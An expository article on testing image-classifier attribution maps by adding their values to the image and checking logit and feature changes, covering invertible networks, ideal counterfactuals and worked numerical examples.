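# Testing attribution maps by applying the changes they suggest to the image

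## What an attribution map says and what the test asks of it

An image classifier, nearly always a neural network, takes an image and returns a score for each category it has learned to tell apart. An attribution map gives each pixel of the image a signed value for its part in one chosen score. The maps are usually shown as heatmaps laid over the photograph, with bright patches supposedly marking what the network used. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute them, and the results often conflict, so either some of the maps are wrong or they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

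One way to check an attribution map is to change each pixel in proportion to the value the map gives it, then run the classifier again and see how its output changes. The edit takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result takes more care and starts with the structure of the classifier.

### The classifier and its last layer

Many image classifiers have two parts. A large non-linear part, written φ, turns the image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), the feature vector. A final linear layer then multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

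f(x) = w·z + b

Here w is the weight vector and f(x) is the logit, the score for a class before the classifier turns it into a probability. In a two-class task, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and a logit of 3 to about 95%. With more classes, each class has its own weight vector and logit.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) write their classifier in this form in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. The form is useful because φ contains all the complicated computation, which leaves a last step that is simple geometry. If the features change by Δz, the logit changes by w·Δz, so only the part of the change that lies along w affects it. Moving the features by α times the weight vector raises the logit by α(w·w).

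### Three maps and a two-pixel example

The simplest attribution map is the gradient map. Its value at pixel i is the slope of the logit with respect to that pixel:

gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Heurich (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretable Machine Learning*, notes that the method as Simonyan and colleagues proposed it in 2013 takes the absolute value of this slope. That yields a saliency map, which shows how strongly a pixel matters but no longer in which direction. Gradient×input keeps the sign and multiplies the slope by the pixel's own value:

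aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs a second image x′ for comparison, the baseline, which is often plain black. The method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies that average by the distance the pixel has travelled:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

A classifier with two pixels can show how much these can differ. Let the features be the pixels, so that z = x, and let f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, where a pixel value of 0 is black and 1 is white. The image is x = (0.2, 0.9), a dark pixel beside a bright one. Its logit is 0.6 − 1.8 + 1 = −0.2.

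| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient×input | 0.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | −2.4 | 0.2 | −2.2 |

Pixel 1 matters most in the gradient map. Pixel 2 matters most in the gradient×input map, because pixel 1 is dark and its gradient is multiplied by a small value. Changing the baseline from black to white reverses both signs. The arithmetic in the table is correct, and the classifier is about as transparent as a classifier can be.

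The last column concerns completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the logit or to its difference from a baseline's logit. Integrated Gradients satisfies this for any network because the integral equals f(x) − f(x′). This difference is −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 with the black baseline and −0.2 − 2 = −2.2 with the white one. Gradient×input gives the same total as Integrated Gradients with the black baseline here only because the classifier is linear. In a deep network, its values need not add up to the logit or to a difference in logits. The gradient map is not designed to satisfy completeness.

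### Sensitivity and contribution

The table reflects two readings of the word "important". On the sensitivity reading, a pixel's value in the map describes how the output would change if the pixel changed. *Full-Gradient Representation (2019)* lists among the intuitive requirements on saliency that a feature is important if changes to it greatly affect the output. On the contribution reading, the value is the pixel's share of the current output. Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* describes Integrated Gradients as a decomposition of the network's prediction into contributions from individual pixels.

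A pixel's contribution to the output can be completely different from the effect of changing that pixel slightly. Heurich gives the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient map assigns the pixel 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns it 1, the entire output. Both are correct, since a small change to the pixel would not affect the output, but raising the pixel from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

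Something similar happened in a network that Heurich trained on a continuous version of exclusive-or, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is high. Every answer depends on both inputs, and the network was about 99% accurate. But the gradient was zero for both inputs over large parts of the input space, because the output had levelled off.

Pixels can also matter as a group when none of them matters much alone. *Full-Gradient Representation* gives the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable if any one pixel is missing but much harder to identify if a whole wheel is. A map with one number per pixel has no obvious way to record that the wheel matters as a unit.

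The distinction matters for the test because applying a map as a change means taking it on the sensitivity reading. Suppose someone adds the Integrated Gradients value of 1 to the pixel in Heurich's function. The pixel goes from 2 to 3 and the output doesn't change. This is evidence against reading the map as a guide to what would raise the score, as people often read heatmaps in practice, but not against the decomposition, which is still complete. Sarpong and Commey warn about a similar mistake. They separate attribution from a feature's causal effect, meaning what the prediction would do under an outside intervention, and hold that gradient-based methods measure that effect only under assumptions that authors rarely state. For an infinitesimal change to the pixels, the gradient gives the effect on the logit by definition, so the warning applies to pixel changes of any real size and to changes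 in the thing photographed.

### Faithful and plausible

An attribution map is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. People tend to confuse the two because a map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird is reassuring. But it is reassuring because it matches a human idea of how to recognise birds, and the network may have learned to recognise branches instead.

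Heurich applied a method that injects noise into a network's internal signals, to find which of them the network can do without, to a classifier of celebrity portraits. For the label "attractive", the resulting map put high values on the background. The map was probably faithful in at least this respect, although it looks wrong. When other researchers had edited portraits to score higher on the same label, using the same kind of network, the backgrounds grew brighter.

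In the opposite case, Heurich ran Integrated Gradients on a smiling portrait. The map was noisy with a black baseline, but neatly concentrated on the relevant part of the face when the baseline was the same portrait with a weaker smile. It improved because the formula's factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero wherever the two portraits agree, which concentrates the map where they differ, whatever the gradients are. By Heurich's measurement, the finished map was on average 77 times closer to the plain difference between the portraits than to the part computed from gradients, so its tidy appearance came almost entirely from the choice of baseline.

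A heatmap also doesn't show which property of a region mattered. Sixt and colleagues created artificial images of block-shaped animals in which colour and shape occupy the same pixels, partly to challenge saliency maps. In their user study, some participants saw regions highlighted by a concept-based method, not an attribution map, and one complained that a highlighted animal could mean colour, shape or rotation. The same objection applies to any heatmap of which regions the network used.

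A record of what the classifier actually depends on would settle the matter. Sixt and colleagues could make one because they controlled how their images were generated and could alter one attribute at a time. Changing the position of the animal's legs flipped 41.7% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 3.9% for the shape of the blocks and 2.6% for the background. Shape pushed the logit in a fairly consistent direction and background did not, although they flipped predictions at similar rates. A straight-line fit accounted for 31% of the variation in the logit change for shape and under 1% for background.

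For ordinary photographs nobody has such a record, so people tend to judge maps by how appealing they look. Heurich observes that new methods are often presented with attractive results on hand-picked samples. Two findings give good reason to distrust such results. Sixt (2024) reports that many methods that modify the backward pass through the network fail a check in which the experimenter randomises the network's weights. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that an adversary can produce arbitrary maps while hardly changing the prediction.

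### The test

The test replaces the viewer's judgement with a measurement. The tester computes the map for a chosen logit and keeps the raw attribution values, with their sign, scale and colour channels, before any processing for display. The tester then multiplies these values by a small step size, adds the result to the image, and runs the classifier on the changed image. The logit check compares the old and new logits to show whether the logit moved as the map predicts. The direction check compares the old and new feature vectors to show whether the change points along the weight vector w, or whether the edit mostly altered features in ways that don't affect this class's score.

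On the two-pixel classifier, adding the gradient map with a step of 0.05 raises the logit by 0.65, and adding gradient×input raises it by 0.27. Integrated Gradients with the white baseline lowers it by 0.38. The features here are the pixels, so the direction check can compare each map directly with the weight vector. The gradient map (3, −2) equals that vector, while the gradient×input map lies at an angle of about 38 degrees to it. The maps must keep their signs, because adding the absolute-value map (3, 2) would brighten pixel 2, which counts against the class. In a deep network, φ is a nonlinear function from pixels to features, so even the gradient map is not guaranteed to move the features along w.

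The test appears to originate in *Interpretability Through Invertibility*, by Leon Sixt, Martin Schuessler, Philipp Weiß and Tim Landgraf, which Heurich's thesis dates to 2021. The paper's abstract reports that gradient-based attribution methods produced meaningless adversarial perturbations. They used an invertible network, which can also run backwards from features to image, and this gave them a reference for what a meaningful change should look like. The 2022 user study by largely the same group also uses an invertible network but does not repeat the test on attribution maps.

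### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that means nothing to a person but strongly alters the model's output. Freiesleben describes the resulting images as counterfactuals (changed inputs that receive a different output) that alter the prediction without altering the thing it is supposed to be about. A photograph of a cat, for example, still shows a cat. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box (2017)* offers the informal explanation that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, 2021) recounts another explanation, that a tiny change to every pixel can add up to a large change in the response, even in linear classifiers.

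A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier's weights average 0.01 in absolute value, shifting every value by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the logit by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Nobody would see the change, but it is enough to take a two-class probability from 5% to 95%.

This matters for the test because an adversarial attack and the test's edit are made in nearly the same way. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers (2023)* describes the standard fast attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, as building adversarial examples from input gradients, and the gradient map is the input gradient of the logit. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) also find that standard gradient-based methods for making counterfactual images tend to produce adversarial examples. By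 definition, adding a gradient map to an image in small enough steps raises the logit wherever the slope is not zero, whether the edit deepens a smile or scatters invisible noise over the whole portrait.

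## Obtaining a reference change from an invertible network

To tell a deeper smile from noise, the tester needs an example of a correct change to compare the edit with. The correct change in the features is easy to write down, because they should move along the weight vector w. (Using w as the reference is itself a choice, and the direction check shows the problems with it.) The hard part is finding the image that has the resulting features.

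An ordinary classifier offers no direct way to find the reference change. A common design reduces the 150,528 values of a colour photograph to about 2,000 features, so a great many images share any given feature vector. Some look like photographs and others like static, and nothing in the classifier favours the photographs. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) also describes ordinary classifiers as mapping many inputs to each output, and avoids the problem by using an invertible network, in which each feature vector belongs to exactly one image.

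### How an invertible network works

Every layer of an invertible network has an exact inverse, so applying the inverses in reverse order recovers the image from its features. Sixt and colleagues built their classifier from such a network, which maps an image x to features z = φ(x), followed by a linear layer that takes z as input. The inverse x = φ⁻¹(z) uses the same weights, so no second model is needed to turn features back into an image.

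Most of the work happens in coupling layers. Gerken (2022) gives the formula for the affine coupling layer, which comes from a 2017 design called RealNVP. The layer splits its input into two parts, copies the first, and uses it to rescale and shift the second:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are neural networks of any complexity. Going backwards, y₁ already gives x₁, so one can compute the same scale and shift again and undo them:

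x₁ = y₁

x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁))

The exponential is never zero, so the division is always defined, and inverting the block does not require inverting s or t. *Estimating Dataset Dimension via Singular Metrics under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also uses coupling blocks that have an analytic inverse even though their sub-networks need not be invertible.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4), and a layer keeps the first value unchanged and applies a scale exp(s(x₁)) = 1 + x₁² and a shift t(x₁) = x₁² to the second. The scale is 1.25 and the shift is 0.25, so y₂ = 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the output is (0.5, 0.75). Because the first value is unchanged, the inverse can compute the same scale and shift from it and recover x₂ = (0.75 − 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.4. The layer is therefore invertible even though the scale and shift functions are not, since a first value of −0.5 would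 give the same scale and shift as 0.5.

A single coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the network has to vary which part it modifies. Sixt and colleagues used the Glow architecture, which mixes the colour and feature channels between coupling layers with an invertible convolution. Their network had 687 layers and 261 million parameters, and the linear classifier took its input from layer 641.

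At the end of each block of layers in the network, half of the channels leave the main path, so the classifier never receives them. The network stores their values and puts them back when it runs in reverse. The inverse is therefore exact only for z together with the stored values, and φ⁻¹ is shorthand for an inverse that uses the values stored from the original image. Without them, many images would share the same z, as in an ordinary classifier.

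### Training for two purposes

Invertibility guarantees that an edited feature vector has a corresponding image, but that image may not look realistic. Sixt and colleagues therefore trained their network simultaneously on a supervised objective, predicting classes correctly, and an unsupervised one, assigning high probability to the training images. They credit the unsupervised objective with making the inverted images look realistic.

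The probability comes from the change-of-variables formula. If the network maps images to vectors that should follow a simple bell-shaped distribution p_Z, the log-probability of an image is

log p(x) = log p_Z(φ(x)) + log |det ∂φ/∂x|

The first term pulls the vectors towards the centre of the distribution. The second measures how much the network stretches space around the image, and keeps the network from scoring well by squeezing every image towards the same point. This determinant would take a lot of computation for most networks, but in a coupling layer its logarithm is the sum of the values of s, which in the two-pixel example is ln 1.25, or about 0.22.

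In the network of Sixt and colleagues, the layers after the classifier's input serve only the unsupervised objective, so φ does not have to produce the bell shape by itself. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) uses another penalty for a similar purpose. It pulls the internal vectors of galaxy images towards a bell-shaped distribution so that edited vectors still produce plausible galaxies. The classification and unsupervised objectives can compete. Hvilshøj and colleagues cite earlier work showing that better classification lowers the quality of generated images.

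### The ideal counterfactual

To raise the logit, add a multiple of the weight vector to the features and run the network backwards:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The resulting image x̃ is the ideal counterfactual. Because the inverse is exact, running the classifier on x̃ returns the features z + αw, so the logit rises by exactly α(w·w). This holds for steps of any size, whereas the gradient's prediction is reliable only for small ones. Setting α = Δy / (w·w) changes the logit by a chosen amount Δy. This is the shortest change to the features that does so, because it moves only along w. The image x̃ may look odd if α is large, because training does little to constrain the network's behavior on features far from those of the training images.

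As an example, let φ be the two-pixel layer, with w = (1, 2) and b = −2. The features of the original image are (0.5, 0.75), so its logit is 0.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 0. For a target logit of 0.5, α must be 0.1 because w·w = 5, and the new features are (0.6, 0.95). Inverting the layer gives a first pixel of 0.6 and a second of (0.95 − 0.36) / 1.36, or about 0.434. The second feature rose twice as much as the first, but pixel 2 has barely changed because brightening pixel 1 already raises the second feature most of the way.

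An isofactual is an image that differs visibly from the original but receives the same output. We can make one by moving the features at right angles to w, which leaves the logit unchanged. In the example, v = (2, −1) is at right angles to w because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Adding 0.1v to the original features gives (0.7, 0.65). The corresponding image has a much darker second pixel, but its logit is still 0.

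| Image | Pixels | Features | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.75) | 0 |
| Ideal counterfactual | (0.6, 0.434) | (0.6, 0.95) | 0.5 |
| Isofactual | (0.7, 0.107) | (0.7, 0.65) | 0 |
| Both edits combined | (0.8, 0.128) | (0.8, 0.85) | 0.5 |

The image in the last row has the same logit as the ideal counterfactual but looks quite different, with pixel 2 darkened instead of brightened. Measuring only the logit would not distinguish the two images. In a network with thousands of features, there is one direction along w and thousands of independent directions at right angles to it, so many possible changes have nothing to do with the class.

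Isofactuals are also informative in their own right, because they show which combinations of changes leave a classifier's score the same. For example, a portrait's hair colour and background might both change while the "smiling" logit stays fixed. Each change could still affect the logit on its own, since the two effects may have cancelled.

### Checks on images with a known answer

Researchers can't tell from the algebra whether the reference image looks right, but they have checked this on images where they knew what should change. Hvilshøj and colleagues took the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, gave each image a random label from 0 to 9 regardless of its digit, and marked the label with a white pixel at one of ten positions in the top left corner. A good counterfactual should move the pixel and leave the digit alone, and theirs did. When they moved the features only as far as the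 boundary between two classes, the pixel almost disappeared, as one might expect of an image equally likely to belong to either.

The ECINN method differs slightly from the formula above. It moves the features along Δ, the difference between the average feature vectors of two classes, and reaches the boundary at α = −(w·z + b) / (w·Δ), where w is the difference between the class centres the model learned. If Δ equals w, the result is the ideal counterfactual with a target logit of 0. The averaging is meant to cancel out whatever differs between images of the same class, such as their backgrounds.

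ECINN worked less well on portraits. When it turned a frown into a smile, hair, skin colour and background stayed largely the same, but some of the images looked unrealistic, and the method had trouble opening and closing mouths. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that their network, with about 40 million parameters, was too small. Changing one classifier's "lipstick" prediction altered the whole face, much as changing a "heavy makeup" prediction did. The two labels nearly always occur together, so the classifier had apparently learned to detect makeup in general.

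Two4Two, a set of synthetic images of block-shaped animals by Sixt and colleagues, is a harder case with several attributes. Each animal is either a Peeky, with one pair of legs moved inwards, or a Stretchy, with that pair moved outwards. The legs' position is a number between 0 and 1, and from 0.48 to 0.52 an animal is equally likely to be either. In and around this range, the animal's colour helps to tell the classes apart, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Shape is correlated with the legs' position, as clear Peekies tend to have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies rounded ones, but it adds no information where the legs are ambiguous. The background colour is independent of the class.

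The invertible network classified 96.7% of the test images correctly. Sixt and colleagues altered one attribute at a time and recorded the size of the logit change and R², the share of the change's variation that a straight-line fit accounts for.

Separately, they followed the ideal counterfactuals across almost the whole range of logits. They measured how much each attribute changed along the way using a second network, which they had trained to predict an image's attributes almost exactly.

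| Attribute | Median logit change when altered alone | R² | Mean change along the ideal counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 2.49 | 0.933 | 0.662 |
| Colour | 0.89 | 0.751 | 0.440 |
| Shape | 0.58 | 0.307 | 0.624 |
| Background | 0.52 | 0.006 | 0.045 |

The counterfactuals changed the three attributes associated with the class and left the background almost unchanged. But the sizes of the changes did not match the importance of the attributes. Shape changed nearly as much as legs and more than colour, although colour had a larger and more consistent effect on the logit, possibly because shape and legs vary together in the training images. An ideal counterfactual shows which changes accompany a higher score, but not how much each contributed.

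Altering the background moved the logit nearly as much as altering the shape did, though in no consistent direction. An attribution map that gives the background some value may therefore be faithful for a single image, even though the background carries no information about the class and the ideal counterfactual would hardly show its effect on the logit.

### What people could learn from the counterfactuals

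The same researchers tested whether such images help people understand a classifier. They collected responses from 240 people, excluded 48 whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstandings, and analysed the remaining 192. Each participant saw one kind of explanation and judged whether legs, colour, background, shape and posture were each relevant to the classifier. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, a second saw a grid of 50 unedited images sorted into five columns by logit, and the third saw highlighted regions from the concept-based method.

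The counterfactual group answered 84.5% of the questions correctly and the grid group 80.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.441). The concept group answered about 32% correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Sixt and colleagues had expected the counterfactuals to beat the grid. Sixt later summed up the study as showing "only a partial improvement" over the baseline.

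The averages combine opposite results for different attributes. Everyone in the counterfactual group recognised that the legs mattered, compared with 86% of the grid group, and 82% recognised that colour did, compared with 59%. The counterfactual group did worse on the background, at 79% against 96%. Twenty-one participants in this group mentioned seeing the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The change they noticed was real, averaging 0.045 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, but they had no way to know that it was too small to count as relevant.

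This result is disappointing for counterfactuals as explanations, but it matters less for their use as a reference, because a tester can compare the features of two images numerically, without anyone having to interpret them. A tester who judges the reference image by eye, however, can make the same mistake about the background as those 12 participants.

### Substitutes for the inverse

Most classifiers in use are not invertible, and results from invertible ones may not carry over to them. The two kinds were similarly accurate in the experiments of Hvilshøj and colleagues, where an invertible network got 7.4% of its "smiling" predictions wrong and Inception-V3, an ordinary network, got 6.6% wrong. For lipstick, the error rates were 4.9% and 5.7% respectively. But Integrated Gradients and three related methods produced much noisier maps on the invertible networks. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect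 this is because ordinary networks contain units that block negative signals, which filters out noise, while invertible networks have such units only inside s and t. They could not confirm this because the ordinary networks also received larger images. Still, a map that fails the test on an invertible network might do better on an ordinary one.

An ordinary classifier has features and a weight vector, so a tester can add a map to an image and measure how the features move, but the reference image is missing. One remedy is to attach an invertible network to the classifier, as *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) does, to recover the information that the classifier's features leave out. This works without retraining the classifier. More often, researchers use a separate generative model, trained to produce realistic images, and search its images for one with a higher score.

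Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, keep the exact inverse but take it from a separate invertible network. This network, g, turns an internal code u into an image, and its inverse turns any image into a code. The method starts with the code of the original image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the classifier's score:

u ← u + λ ∂f(g(u))/∂u

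For small λ, the corresponding step in the image is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the matrix J·Jᵀ, where J describes how the image responds to small changes in the code. The classifier's gradient often has a component that points away from realistic images, and this matrix shrinks that component. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the component vanishes for a well-trained network in the limit where the real images lie on an infinitely thin surface. They also tried the method on points along a spiral in three dimensions, where they could measure the distance from the data directly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance from the spiral was 2.34 with the ordinary gradient and 0.01 with the adjusted one.

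On photographs, the method turned hair blond where the ordinary gradient produced noise, and its changes transferred better to a simple classifier that was not used in the search. But J comes from the generative network, so a different generative network could lead to a different counterfactual for the same classifier. In the approach of Sixt and colleagues, by contrast, w and φ are both part of the classifier, but Dombrowski and colleagues point out that this approach works only for a linear, two-class classifier trained on top of the invertible network.

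Invertible networks also need a lot of memory, because they have to carry as many values as the image has. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) uses smaller codes. An encoder E compresses the image x into a code, a generator G reconstructs the image from the code, and gradient steps change the code until the classifier's output reaches a target. For handwritten digits, the code has 64 numbers instead of 784. Since G(E(x)) is only approximately x, the image may change before the search begins. With the generator StyleGAN3, some reconstructed portraits had a different profile, eyes or hair. A tester can detect part of this problem by comparing the classifier's logit for the reconstruction with its logit for the original.

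The more serious loss is control over the direction of the change. An invertible classifier gives the counterfactual the features z + αw by construction, whereas a search with a separate generator stops when the score is high enough, and the features may have moved in any direction that raises it. The formula α(w·w) no longer predicts the logit either. The tester can measure the direction and the logit afterwards, but may find that the supposed reference change moved the features in a direction other than w.

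Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce more realistic pictures but introduce further influences on the result. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) add noise to the image and use the classifier's gradient to guide its removal. With ordinary classifiers, this barely changed the image visibly and gave results similar to adversarial examples. They therefore used the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and rotated it where necessary to within a fixed angle of the first classifier's gradient. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, a small step along the rotated gradient still raises the first classifier's score. But the visible changes then depend partly on what the second classifier has learned.

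Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use the diffusion model as a filter instead. They run an adversarial attack on the image, but add a little noise and then remove it before the image reaches the classifier, to filter out fine adversarial patterns. The filter can also make unwanted changes, such as a new hairstyle when the target is a smile. A second stage restores the parts of the image that changed least, which helps with small unwanted changes but may not help with ones as large as a new hairstyle.

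*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a general problem with counterfactuals from generative models, which may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned a normal image looks like, or chance effects of the search. The paper avoids using a generator and instead looks for a close image that the classifier assigns to the target class, even if it is not the most realistic one, but an adversarial image can also meet these criteria.

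*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions. A faithful counterfactual must be realistic, similar realistic images must also receive the new class, and the change must align with the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. That direction plays the role of w in an invertible classifier. In pixel space, though, it is the direction of the gradient, which Dombrowski and colleagues expect to lead away from realistic images, so the first and last conditions can conflict.

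## Applying the raw values to the image and checking the logit

A tester can add an attribution map to an image without an inverse or a generative model, and so can run the logit check on any classifier for which the map is available. The edit is simple, but a careless choice in preparing it can make a good map fail the check or a poor map pass.

### Choosing the output and keeping the raw values

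The map must be computed from the same output that the tester measures. Logits suit the check better than probabilities, which level off when the classifier is confident. In a two-class task, the slope of the probability p equals the slope of the logit times p(1 − p). That factor falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to about 0.0003 at a logit of 8, where the gradient of the probability almost vanishes. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) uses logits for this reason. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1, so a tester who records logits has to compute the map from the logit as well.

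When a classifier has several classes, an edit can raise the logit of one class and still lower its probability. Suppose an edit raises the "cat" logit from 5 to 6 and the "dog" logit from 6 to 8. The map for "cat" passes the check, but if the other classes have much lower logits, the probability of "cat" falls from 27% to 12%. Someone who wants to know why the classifier prefers one class to another can compute the map for the difference between the two logits and measure how the edit changes that difference.

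Programs that draw heatmaps usually discard information needed for the check. Grabska-Barwińska notes that they commonly add up the values for the colour channels so that the map can be laid over the picture. If the slopes for a pixel's red, green and blue values are 3, −2 and −1, they add up to 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant. But adding 0.05 times each slope to its own channel raises the logit by 0.05 × (9 + 4 + 1) = 0.7. The FullGrad method takes absolute values and then rescales them to between 0 and 1. Slopes of 3, −2 and 1 would become 1, 0.5 and 0, which loses the sign of the second and hides the effect of the third.

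Multiplying the whole map by one positive number is harmless because the direction stays the same. Many classifiers receive normalised images. Normalisation subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides the result by that channel's standard deviation. A map computed for the normalised values should be added to the normalised image, because adding it to the original pixels would change its direction if the standard deviations differ between channels.

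### Choosing a step size

Maps from different methods can differ greatly in magnitude, so using the same multiplier for all of them would favour the larger ones. To compare methods, the tester can divide each map h by its length ‖h‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The same multiplier then moves the image the same distance for every map.

That distance can be very small. In the earlier example of a linear classifier for colour photographs, suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Adding 0.1 times the gradient map then raises the logit by 1.5 while changing each value by a quarter of a brightness level. The tester has to keep the edited image in floating-point numbers, because saving it as an ordinary image file would round every value back to its original.

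A suitable step is harder to guess for a deep network. Elliott recounts an explanation of adversarial images based on exploding gradients, in which the effect of a fixed-size input change on the response grows exponentially with the network's depth. If that explanation is right, a step that hardly affects one classifier may be far too large for another.

### One step, repeated steps or a continuous path

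The simplest edit is a single step, x̃ = x + εh, where ε is the step size. The tester can also take many small steps along the same map and record the logit after each one to see how it changes along the way. The small steps produce the same final image as one large step of the same total size, even if the tester clips pixel values to the valid range after each step, because each pixel only moves in one direction.

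Alternatively, the tester can recompute the map after every step, since the edited image has a map of its own:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ε h(xₖ)

As the steps get smaller, the image approaches a continuous path that satisfies dx/dt = h(x), where t is the sum of the step sizes so far, so it always moves in the direction of its current map. If h is the gradient map, this is gradient ascent, which Gerken (2021) uses to create adversarial examples. In one portrait, gradient ascent raised the probability of "blonde" from about 0.01 to about 0.99, which for a two-class probability is a rise of about 9.2 in the logit.

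A classifier whose input is a single pixel can show how the procedures differ. Let its logit be f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which is highest for mid-grey (0.5) and zero for black and white. The pixel starts at 0.2, where the logit is 0.64 and the gradient is 4 − 8x = 2.4. The step sizes add up to 0.3 for each procedure.

| Procedure | Final pixel | Final logit |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
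| 30 steps of 0.01, fixed map | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 30 steps of 0.01, recomputed map | 0.475 | 0.998 |

The gradient's sign correctly indicates that the pixel should be brighter, but a single large step overshoots and lowers the logit. Over 30 steps along the fixed map, the logit would climb almost to 1 after 12 steps and then fall. Recomputing the map prevents the overshoot because the gradient shrinks as the pixel approaches mid-grey.

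But recomputing the map at each step tests the method on a series of edited images rather than testing the heatmap that somebody looked at, and the new maps may soon differ from the original. It can also take a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient computations for one Integrated Gradients map at 20 to 300, so a path of 100 steps would need 2,000 to 30,000 for one image.

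A small step along the fixed map is the better way to test a particular heatmap. Recomputing the map after each step is more useful for producing a change large enough to see. The two procedures can give opposite results, so a published result means little unless it is reported with the procedure, the step size and the number of steps.

### The predicted change in the logit

For a small edit, each pixel changes the logit by its slope times the amount by which the pixel changes. Adding these effects for the edit εh gives

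f(x + εh) − f(x) ≈ ε ∇f(x)·h

where ∇f is the gradient map. The approximation leaves out curvature, whose effect grows with the square of the step size. In the two-pixel classifier built from a coupling layer, the gradient at the image (0.5, 0.4) is (3.8, 2.5). For a step of 0.01 along the gradient map, the formula predicts a rise of 0.207 and the actual rise is 0.213. For a step of 0.1, it predicts 2.07 and the actual rise is 2.74, so a step ten times as large makes the error roughly a hundred times as large. The steps that Sixt and colleagues take along w in feature space have no such error.

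Many classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which keep positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If these are the only nonlinear parts, the logit is a piecewise linear function of the image. The prediction is then exact until the image crosses into another linear piece, although in a large network a very small change may be enough for this.

For a continuous path, the logit changes at the rate ∇f·h, so the total change is the integral

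f(x(T)) − f(x(0)) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇f(x(t))·h(x(t)) dt

In the mid-grey example, the gradient along the path is 2.4e^(−8t). Integrating its square from t = 0 to t = 0.3 gives 0.357, which takes the logit from 0.64 to 0.997. The 30 separate steps ended at 0.998. The first-order formula for a single step of 0.3 predicts a rise of 1.73, although this classifier's logit cannot exceed 1.

Both formulas hold for any map, even a bad one, because they use the true gradient. If the measured change disagrees with ε∇f·h at a very small step, the likely cause is a bug in the code. To test the map, the prediction has to come from the map itself. If the map is read as sensitivity, hᵢ is the slope for pixel i, so changing that pixel by εhᵢ should raise the logit by εhᵢ². For the whole map, the predicted rise is ε‖h‖², which the tester can compare with the measured rise. Many maps have an arbitrary scale, and for those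 it makes more sense to check only whether the logit rises.

### Why the gradient map always passes

If h is the gradient map, the predicted and actual changes are both about ε‖∇f‖². This is positive unless the gradient is zero everywhere, so the gradient map passes whenever the step is small enough. It would also pass on an untrained network with random weights, so a pass is very weak evidence that the map shows anything meaningful.

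For other maps, whether the logit rises or falls depends on the angle θ between the map h and the gradient ∇f, since ∇f·h = ‖∇f‖‖h‖cos θ. The logit rises if θ is below 90 degrees and falls if it is above. The table gives the first-order change for several maps, where gᵢ is the slope at the image and ḡᵢ is the average slope the method uses. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with added noise.

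| Map | Value at pixel i | Logit change divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gᵢ | Σ gᵢ² |
| Absolute gradient | abs(gᵢ) | Σ gᵢ abs(gᵢ) |
| SmoothGrad | ḡᵢ | Σ ḡᵢgᵢ |
| Gradient×input | xᵢgᵢ | Σ xᵢgᵢ² |
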